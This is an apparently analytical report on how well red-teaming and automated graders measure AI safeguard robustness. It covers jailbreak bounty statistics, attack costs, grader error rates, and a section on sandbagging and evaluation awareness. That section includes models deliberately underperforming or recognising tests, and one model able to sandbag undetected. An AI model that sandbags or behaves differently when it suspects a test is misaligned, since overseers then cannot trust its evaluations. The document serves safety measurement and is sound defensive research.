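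The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a more usable version. A few people passed every level of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak, so the prototype's clean result didn't hold for the more usable version.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, reports red-teaming campaigns against four defences that refuse far fewer harmless requests. Participants faced eight questions, and the top prize rose to between $25,000 and $35,000.

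| Defence | Queries from red-teamers | Attacks that answered more than five questions | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

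The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the earlier design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The one universal jailbreak against the second design took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the other two designs.

The production version had the fewest serious weaknesses per query, but that rate is based on a single weakness, which is too little evidence to rank it. Its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand queries, above the 0.019 that Anthropic measured for the earlier design. The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weak evidence that the production version is safer. If it had been as vulnerable to universal jailbreaks as the earlier design, 198,000 queries would still have produced none about 32% of the time.

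For the two-classifier design, which received far more queries, the same calculation gives only 4%. A footnote in the paper discloses that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this design, with substantial effort and automated tools. Even the clean result that looks most convincing in the table therefore reflects only what bounty hunters could do.

These comparisons are rough because Anthropic replaced half the questions and changed the rewards before the last two campaigns, and because queries from the same person aren't independent. Neither problem affects the footnote. A developer that relied on the 569,000 queries would have wrongly concluded that skilled attackers couldn't find a universal jailbreak for the design.

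### From ten minutes to seven hours

Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute are among the most experienced attackers of AI models. By December 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

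*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute's team (Davies, 2025), gives the times behind that ratio as about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second.

The 40-fold figure partly depends on what the testers already knew. They broke the first model with a public attack they had seen before, so the 10 minutes covers using the attack but not inventing it. If the attack that broke the second model became public, the next person might break that model in 10 minutes too, so a time-to-jailbreak result can quickly go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

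The testers had also improved. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. The safeguards might have improved more than 40-fold against attackers who had learned nothing in those six months.

A single figure for how long a model takes to break means little, because the time can vary widely with the type of harm. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The team has seen much less progress on models with public weights, since attackers can remove the safeguards from their own copies. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and the institute adds that an answer can count as a success even if it is inaccurate or too hard for a beginner to follow.

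The seven-hour figure doesn't conflict with the thousands of hours in Anthropic's campaign. The institute hasn't named the two models, and its staff attack AI systems as their job, while Anthropic's participants ranged from professionals to newcomers. Measuring how many bounty hours equal one specialist hour would require giving both groups the same system, questions and definition of success.

### What an expert added to a random search

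FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, compared random and expert-guided attacks on the same models. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) draws on 67 jailbreaking techniques, most adapted from public sources. Software combined these techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The researchers tested the attacks on requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

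| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random combinations to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and choosing at random would find one after about 16 tries on Grok or 56 on Gemini. With the expert's choices, it would take one or two tries on Grok and two or three on Gemini. This saves so few tries that hiring the expert would probably cost more than the random search.

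On Grok and Gemini, the expert's attacks worked best in nearly the same areas as random attacks, with a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more efficiently.

However, the study gave the expert little freedom. The red-teamer had to use the same 67 techniques, spread the attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies, and avoid tailoring them to any model. Nobody could change an attack after seeing how a model responded. The study therefore measured how much it helps to know which existing tricks work, but not how much it helps to invent new ones or follow up signs of weakness, which are the main reasons to hire an expert.

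The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that known, fixed attacks don't work on these models, even when an expert chooses the attacks. Timm and colleagues call their test a minimum standard and say attacks that adapt to the model can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems.

The $14,200 figure is an average cost, so some attackers would succeed for less. None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, which by the rule of three means that the success rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a random search would take at least 333 attempts on average, which the researchers converted into dollars. If the true rate were exactly 3 in 1,000, someone who spent $1,420 would have nearly a 10% chance of success. A better method than random search could raise that chance.

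The lower prices also depend on the assumed attacker. For hacking with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost at $24. The technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who first screens each attack on a few requests, and $954 for one who tests every attack in full. The models rank in the same order under every method, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

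The announcement also overstates the result by claiming that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". According to the technical report, neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5.

Even the biology result is uncertain, because a human check of a sample of answers found that the automatic grader had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The grader probably does better on the most complete answers, since it still scored ten of the expert's attacks on the older Grok 4.3 as universal in biology. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in hacking, where the grader missed only 11% of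 successes.

Grader errors are less of a concern for the best-defended models. Human reviewers also checked 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second check they found no successful jailbreaks that the grader had missed. They didn't do the same for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How small chances add up

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

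An attack that succeeds only 1.4% of the time is still likely to work if someone repeats it enough. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 50% after 49 attempts and 76% after 100. At a 2.9% success rate, it is 95% after 100 attempts. Success here means getting one harmful answer, which is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the 76% could be far from the truth. Suppose one attack strategy in ten works 14% of the time and the other nine never work. The average success rate is still 1.4%. An attacker who picks one strategy and uses it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because that strategy probably never works. An attacker who picks ten strategies and tries each ten times has about a 56% chance. The developer would measure the same 1.4% in either case.

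Gray Swan's public competitions show how unevenly success can be spread among participants. In results covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a person who made the average number of attempts, about 1,260, would almost certainly succeed at least once.

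Some of the others probably made only a few attempts, and the models differed in strength, so skill doesn't explain the whole gap. But people who find an attack that works can reuse it, while people without a good idea may fail hundreds of times. An average success rate overstates the danger from a typical person and understates it from the best attackers.

An attacker who adapts to a model's replies can also become more likely to succeed as the conversation goes on. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single messages and with longer conversations. According to Cisco, which published the work, success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% when the attacker could adapt. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so a developer can't estimate a persistent attacker's success rate by multiplying the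 single-message rate by a fixed factor.

A company can make it harder for attackers to keep trying by banning accounts that repeatedly send suspicious requests, though most tests don't include such bans. With bans in place, the success rate per attempt would matter most for attackers who can easily open new accounts or whose requests don't look suspicious.

### From test hours to hours in the outside world

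A developer whose red-teamers found no break-ins can still estimate how many to expect after release. If attackers succeed at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to prompts, so after 3,000 hours without a break-in, the rate could still be as high as one break-in per 1,000 hours. If comparable attackers then spend 50,000 hours on the released model, they could succeed up to 50 times on average.

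The limit falls to 32 successes using the best estimate of 4,720 hours for Anthropic's 2025 campaign. It would be 46 at the low end of the researchers' confidence interval for those hours and 20 at the high end. For the 1,736 clean hours on the production version in 2026, the limit is 86, so the newer result is weaker evidence judged by hours alone.

These are upper limits, and the real number could be zero, though that is unlikely. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a clean record, after 3,000 clean hours there is only about a 6% chance that the next 50,000 will also be clean.

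A developer can't fix this by buying more hours of testing, either. It would need about 2.9 million hours without a successful break to be 95% confident that the chance of even one success in those 50,000 hours is below 5%. The developer should instead assume that somebody will break the safeguards, and plan how to notice and respond.

The calculation needs several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful:

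- **The attackers are equally skilled.** Experts broke Anthropic's two-classifier design after bounty hunters had failed, so an hour outside may be worth many test hours. It may also be worth much less, since most people who try to misuse a chatbot aren't experts.
- **Hours are interchangeable.** Anthropic's 183 active participants spent about 26 hours each on average. The universal jailbreak that later took 100 hours might never turn up in a campaign where everyone stops after 26, however many people join.
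- **The success rate stays constant.** Attackers learn from their failures and from each other. One published jailbreak could turn a single success into thousands.
- **The system stays the same.** A result for a prototype that refuses 44% of traffic shouldn't be applied to a product that refuses 0.05%.
- **Everyone outside faces the same safeguards.** Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap of 11 months in which the company's biological classifiers didn't cover its contractors. No amount of red-teaming on the protected system could limit the risk from those conversations.

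Treating each person as one trial is easier to defend than calculating a rate per hour, because it doesn't assume that hours are interchangeable. None of the 183 participants succeeded, so the success rate among similar people who make a similar effort is probably below 1.6%. This limit doesn't cover what a person could do in 500 hours. A developer worried about well-funded groups would learn more from ten teams that each spend 300 hours than from 183 people who each spend a few days, even though the total hours are similar.

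### Whether software can replace the experts

Automated attackers are the obvious way to get more testing for the same money. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used AI models to attack three of Anthropic's models, with no human expert involved. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to hacking. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful.

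In the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst, though Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain some of the difference. A developer can't assume that a new version will resist attacks as well as the last one did.

Fixed attacks succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each of the two models tested against them. The most successful attacks adapted to the model's refusals. This fits the results of Timm and colleagues, who used only fixed attacks and recorded no successful attacks on Fable 5.

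When the adaptive attacks worked, they usually did so within one or two revisions, and further revisions added little. This is another sign that attempts aren't independent, since a request that fails at first will probably keep failing with this kind of attacker. Running the same software for ten times as long may therefore add much less than ten times the evidence.

Franco's results show that an attacker needs no expertise to get some harmful answers from some of the best-defended models. They don't show that software can get weapons advice from Fable 5, because the study counted single harmful answers, many of them on subjects that companies defend less heavily, and the attacks didn't have to work across a whole class of requests.

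Older evidence favoured human attackers over automated ones. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues found that humans succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit attack success rates. But those low rates mostly came from automated attacks that sent a single message, while the humans could hold a conversation, as automated attackers now can too. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the attackers being human rather than from the extra turns.

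In more recent work, software often outperforms people at breaking safeguards, as it did against the experts working by hand in Wei and colleagues' test. Software is clearly the better choice for trying many known techniques and for repeating the same test on every new version of a model.

The case for experts is strongest after automated attacks have failed. FAR.AI's random search found nothing in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and running it again would mostly repeat attacks that don't work. Expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-classifier design after a large bounty campaign had missed it. People can also notice unexpected faults that an automated attacker might never test for, such as the software error in the 2025 campaign.

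Those experts also used automated tools, so human and automated red-teaming partly overlap. Some participants in Anthropic's 2025 campaign had other AI models help them. In the campaign against the production version, red-teamers sent about 114 queries an hour, which suggests that many of them used scripts. As the tools improve, an expert can try more in each hour. Even if safeguards withstood 3,000 expert hours in 2025, a developer can't infer from that how they would do against 3,000 expert hours today.

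A sensible first step is to run the automated search and fix whatever it finds. If a universal jailbreak can be found for $58, the developer doesn't need to pay experts to learn that the model's safeguards are weak. Once the cheap attacks stop working, the developer should give experts the same tools, tell them how the defences work, and let at least some of them spend hundreds of hours on a single line of attack.

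## How a test can miss a danger that is there

Extra expert hours help when a test misses a danger by chance, because a later attempt may succeed, but not when every attempt has the same flaw. Suppose a red-teaming campaign catches a dangerous model 90% of the time, and separate campaigns miss independently. Three campaigns would all miss the model only once in 1,000 cases. If there is also a 5% chance that all the teams use a method that can't detect this danger, the chance that three campaigns miss it rises to about 5.1%, and even a hundred campaigns can't bring it below 5%.

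In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six open models. Four refused all 100 single-message attacks, so the zero-failure bound puts their failure rates below about 3%. In four-turn conversations, attacks on the same four models succeeded between 5% and 76% of the time, even with a monitor checking for harmful requests. The bound was valid only for single messages, and testing a thousand more of them would not have shown how the models behave in conversations.

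A test can miss a real danger when testers don't draw out a model's full ability, the model behaves differently under test, or graders misjudge its answers.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. If testers do it badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a claim about a model's ability describes only one test set-up unless it explains how the testers elicited that ability. It cites Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that giving models tools and better support often lets them succeed at tasks they had failed. Prompting also affects performance, as the one-sentence hints on LabBench showed.

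Computing budget can make a large difference. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six leading models far more tokens than testers usually allow. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, in some runs telling them whether each answer was correct. These were the average gains from the larger token budgets:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
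|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, so a developer that tests with the same budget every year may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

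Repeated submissions added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 9 points when models didn't. Hackers often get this feedback from the attack itself, which either works or fails. Someone following a model's advice on growing a virus might wait weeks to find out whether it was right. A test that allows only one answer could therefore understate a model's help with hacking by more than its help with biology.

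Fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples, can reveal abilities that prompting misses. Researchers study this with models they have trained to hide an ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier study, *The Elicitation Game* (2025), in which prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but changing the model's internal activity could not. The newer paper reports a method of changing this activity that worked as well as fine-tuning on eleven "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. This method doesn't require a set of correct answers, which is useful if the answers are too dangerous to write down.

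However, a change that unlocked abilities hidden by fine-tuning didn't unlock those hidden by a prompt, and vice versa. The researchers also knew that each model was hiding something. A developer testing a new model doesn't know whether it is, so a failure to unlock anything is weaker evidence than a success.

Refusals can also hide ability. To account for this, developers can test a version that wasn't trained to refuse, or they can adjust the score. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15, the adjustment raises its score from 60% to 75%. The commentary suggests that Astra's few large improvements on biology tests may have come mostly from this adjustment. The adjusted score could rise if a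 new model refuses more often than the old one without being any more capable. The 75% is an upper bound only for this set-up, because better tools or a larger budget might turn some of the 25 wrong answers into correct ones.

How hard testers should try depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy of scaling its elicitation to the resources of plausible attackers, using methods that include fine-tuning, tools and teams of AI agents. The reviewers gave the company 75% for this, but wanted it to state what resources it assumed attackers had and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the company tried as hard as an attacker would.

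### Whether more effort would still raise the score

A tester can check for weak elicitation by looking at whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in token budget if the recent trend continued. For example, if a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, the slope is 3 ÷ log₁₀ 2, or about 10 points. The researchers call the remaining growth weak if the slope is below 1.

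On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still above that level at 50 million tokens. Their scores were therefore lower bounds on what the models could do, and a developer that treated the scores as maximums would have underestimated the danger.

A flat curve is less informative because it shows only that more of the same effort doesn't help. On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing, but repeated submissions raised performance by about 14 points on a pass-or-fail version of the scoring. In a simulated 32-step cyberattack, the scores of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

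A developer should change the tools, prompts, training and number of attempts one at a time to see whether any change raises the model's score. It can also give one expert team twice as long as another. If the extra time produces much better results, the shorter campaign was too short to support a claim that the model lacks the ability.

### Models that behave differently under test

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not this changes its behaviour. If a model sandbags on a weapons test, a false capability claim can look true. False claims about its safeguards and conduct can also look true if it refuses more often or follows rules more carefully in tests than in real use.

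*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which leading models sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, after reading that high scores would lead to shutdown or the removal of their abilities. In the paper's own experiments on coding tasks, models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform, but then produced correct code. A stated plan to sandbag therefore doesn't prove that a score is too low.

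The evidence for current models is more worrying, though it mostly concerns what they can do when instructed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers told it to evade monitoring, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks. OpenAI's experiments don't establish that it was, but they do mean that failing to detect sandbagging is weak evidence that none occurred.

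Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is common enough to have changed what evaluators will conclude. Forkast reported that Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra samples at high reasoning effort. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

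Repeating a test doesn't solve this problem. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes. According to its system card, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often said the scenarios were tests. Anthropic had many scenarios, but all were variations on three basic stories, so it expected the model to recognise the rest even when the model didn't say so.

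Suppose a dangerous model never misbehaves when a conversation looks like a test. It will pass every such test, just as a perfectly safe model would. Because both models are equally likely to produce clean results, the likelihood ratio is 1 after one clean result and still 1 after a thousand, so the developer should not change its estimate of the danger. New red teams help only if their conversations look less like tests.

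The same doubt applies to OpenAI's hacking exercises, in which Astra never took the forbidden shortcut. The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* disputes that result partly because the model may have recognised the exercise as a test. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that readers should consider the absence of failures together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

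### What the available checks can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's written reasoning | Statements that a conversation is a test | Awareness that the model doesn't mention |
| Ask the model to sort tests from real conversations | Whether the tests look different from real use | Whether the difference affects behaviour |
| Measure its internal activity | Signs that it separates tests from real use | Whether those signs affect behaviour |
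| Suppress those signs and repeat the test | Whether behaviour changes | Awareness that the suppression doesn't reach |
| Fine-tune it on the task | Some hidden abilities | Abilities that the training fails to unlock |

Written reasoning is the easiest of these to check, but it gives only a lower bound on how often a model is aware of being tested. Heidari and colleagues measured the internal activity of six open models and used it to build scores for how test-like each prompt was. In every model, the best of these scores rated a benchmark prompt as more test-like than an ordinary user's prompt over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested.

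This doesn't prove that the models usually recognised tests without saying so. Benchmark prompts differ from ordinary chats in style and subject, and the scores may have picked up some of those differences. The scores also did little to predict which answers would mention a test. But three of the models mentioned tests more often when their internal activity was pushed towards the test-like side, so the signal seems to have some connection with awareness.

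Suppressing the signal of test awareness is a more direct check, because it can show whether awareness changes what a model does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases the model became more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other experiments, which had mixed results. In one, adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, but in another, on open models, similar changes had little effect on the answers. A high rate of awareness therefore doesn't prove that the original results were wrong, but it is a reason to run this check.

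The check also needs a positive control. The same paper describes a model trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its code only during tests. If suppressing the signs of testing removes the annotations, the method works on at least one model whose behaviour depends on being tested.

Testers can also make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test transcripts with records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A model might recognise a test from its environment, such as an unconvincing reply from a simulated tool, which testers can fix. It might also recognise a test because the task gives it control over something so dangerous that nobody would normally let a model control it. That is harder to fix, because the dangerous task is the reason for the test.

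### When reported successes are not real

Even if a model shows its full ability, someone has to judge whether each attack worked. A grader's *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of real successes it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless answers it flags. The share of reported successes that are real depends on both rates and on *prevalence*, the share of all attempts that succeeded.

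Suppose 5% of 1,000 attempts really succeed, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. There are 50 real successes, of which it flags 45. It also flags 285 of the 950 failures. That makes 330 reported successes, and only 45 of them, or about 14%, are real. In general:

share real = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

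The result is poor even though the grader catches most real successes, because there are 19 failures for every success. *Agentic Security*, which works through this case, considers sending the 330 flagged answers to a second grader with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If the two graders make independent errors, the second will flag about 38 of the real successes and 28 or 29 of the failures, so about 57% of the answers flagged by both will be real successes.

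But the two graders together catch only 38 of the original 50 successes, while the first alone caught 45. Requiring both to agree makes reported successes more believable, at the expense of making a report of no successes less believable. If the second grader makes the same mistakes as the first, adding it may not improve the reports.

### How a grader creates a false clean result

A grader that marks many harmful answers as harmless can make a dangerous model look safe. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated graders with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose language models caught 5.9%, 17.4% and 64.8% of the harmful answers.

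If a test produces five harmful answers and the grader has an independent 17.4% chance of catching each one, the grader will miss all five about 38% of the time. The developer would then report a clean result.

The zero-failure bound has to allow for failures the grader misses. After 520 prompts with nothing flagged, the usual bound on the failure rate is 0.57%. If the grader catches only 17.4% of failures (its sensitivity), the bound rises to 0.57% divided by 0.174, or about 3.3%. The developer could get back to 0.57% with about 3,000 prompts, but only if the grader misses failures at random. If it always misses failures written in a certain style, more prompts won't reveal them.

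Gao found signs of this second kind of error. Adding harmless framing around an answer, while leaving the harmful part unchanged, reversed between 57% and 100% of the general-purpose models' correct verdicts, compared with 3.4% of the classifier's. An opening refusal was often enough, so a model that apologises and then complies could look safe. The study used small models with simple instructions, and larger ones might do better. An opening refusal also misled a human reviewer in two of the 80 answers that Gao had people check.

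Testers can also get a false clean result from how they record ungraded attempts. *Agentic Security* reports that software often counts an attempt as a failure if the answer was cut off, blocked or impossible to grade. These may be the attempts that were working best. If 20 of the 50 real successes in the earlier example were ungradable, the grader would judge only the other 30 and flag about 27 of them. Testers should report ungraded attempts separately so that readers can see how many there were.

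### How well automated graders agree with people

The studies disagree about how reliable automated graders are, partly because they tested the graders on different answers. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), an automated grader agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers. All five errors were false alarms, so the grader made the models look less safe than they were.

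*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two experts check 270 answers. The automated grader agreed with them on 86.7%. The paper gives the grader's miss rate as 9.6%, which is 26 misses divided by all 270 answers. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 answers were harmful, so the grader missed about 13% of the harmful ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 answers to attacks on four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, automated graders did little better than chance. Sometimes nearly all the graders agreed on the wrong answer, so taking a vote among them wouldn't have helped. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

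The study probably makes graders look worse than they would in ordinary use, because it included only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. For the same reason, the study can't measure how many harmful answers that other grader missed, which is what matters most for a clean result.

Graders also disagree about what counts as success. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 model-written answers that were meant to sound harmful but were deliberately wrong. Five grading methods marked between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. The researchers' own method, which checks each step against information on the web, still marked 42% as successful. On three of four public benchmarks, it reclassified as invalid between 22% and 51% of a sample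 of answers previously counted as successes.

Wu and colleagues didn't independently verify that each of the 154 answers was wrong. Even if all of them were, they would still count against a safeguard claim, though not against a capability claim. Developers therefore need to decide which claim they are testing before telling graders what to count.

### Why attack success rates can be hard to compare

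An attack success rate combines the model's behaviour with the grader's errors. On average, the reported rate equals:

true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* shows how a grader's errors can make two equally unsafe systems appear different. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, it detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. A developer would wrongly conclude that the first system was safer.

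Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example with 1,000 attempts, the reported rate is 33%, and the correction gives the true rate of 5%. But if the false-positive rate were 32% instead of 30%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of only 1.7%. A developer using this correction needs accurate error rates for the model and attacks it is testing, and can't just take them from another study.

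The number of tries also affects a test's result. The same paper examines a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method got 392 answers to each request and succeeded if the answer that looked most harmful was in fact harmful, while the second got one answer. With 392 tries, even a request that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time will almost certainly draw one, so the scores don't show which method is better.

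Some benchmarks also include requests that a model has no reason to refuse. In one paper, researchers checked ten requests about political activities that another study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy, and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case. A high attack success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, and a low one may mean only that the model refuses too much.

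### Which errors more testers would reduce

Adding testers reduces errors that vary from person to person, such as a missed idea or a careless grading decision. It can also improve elicitation if the new testers bring better tools or different skills. But if every team has the same small token budget or a model that refuses to answer, the developer should raise the budget or remove the refusals before hiring anyone else.

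If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, adding testers will mostly produce more of the same test behaviour. The developer needs to suppress signs that the model is aware of being tested, fine-tune the model, or compare the tests with real use. None of these methods is reliable enough alone, so a capability claim is stronger if it rests on several of them.

Extra human reviewers help with random grading mistakes, but a mistake shared by every copy of an automated grader remains however many copies are run. Experts can check for such mistakes by reading 300 randomly chosen answers that the grader marked as harmless, which would take 15 hours at three minutes each. If none is harmful, the rule of three implies that probably fewer than about 1% of all the answers marked harmless are harmful.

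That isn't enough for very rare harms, since 1% of 100,000 answers is still 1,000. The developer can also mix answers known to be harmful into the grader's workload. If the grader flags every one of 59 such answers, it probably catches at least 95% of answers of that kind. The planted answers should include partial help, unusual formats and refusals followed by compliance, because a grader that catches only obvious cases could otherwise pass this check and still miss harmful answers that are harder to spot.

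## Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute needed more than seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for one model. That time is a measure of how hard the safeguards were to break, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe. The delay would hardly matter to someone who expects to spend a year making a weapon. To estimate the risk, a developer also has to know who would attack, how long they would keep trying, and how much closer the model's answers would bring them to causing harm.

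*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could turn red-team effort into an estimate of risk. The AI Security Institute, which worked on the project, explains the aim in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. If developers can work out how much resistance a given level of risk requires, they can use a red-team result to decide whether to release a model.

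The developer's top-level claim is that, with safeguards in place, the AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, such as a certain number of deaths a year. This is a safeguard claim because the developer already knows that the model is dangerous without safeguards.

The calculation covers only one route to harm and only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer must argue separately that the model adds no serious risk in any other way. That would be difficult for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

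### Measuring the delay

Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). The results give each red-teamer an *evasion curve*, which plots requests fulfilled against time spent getting around the safeguards.

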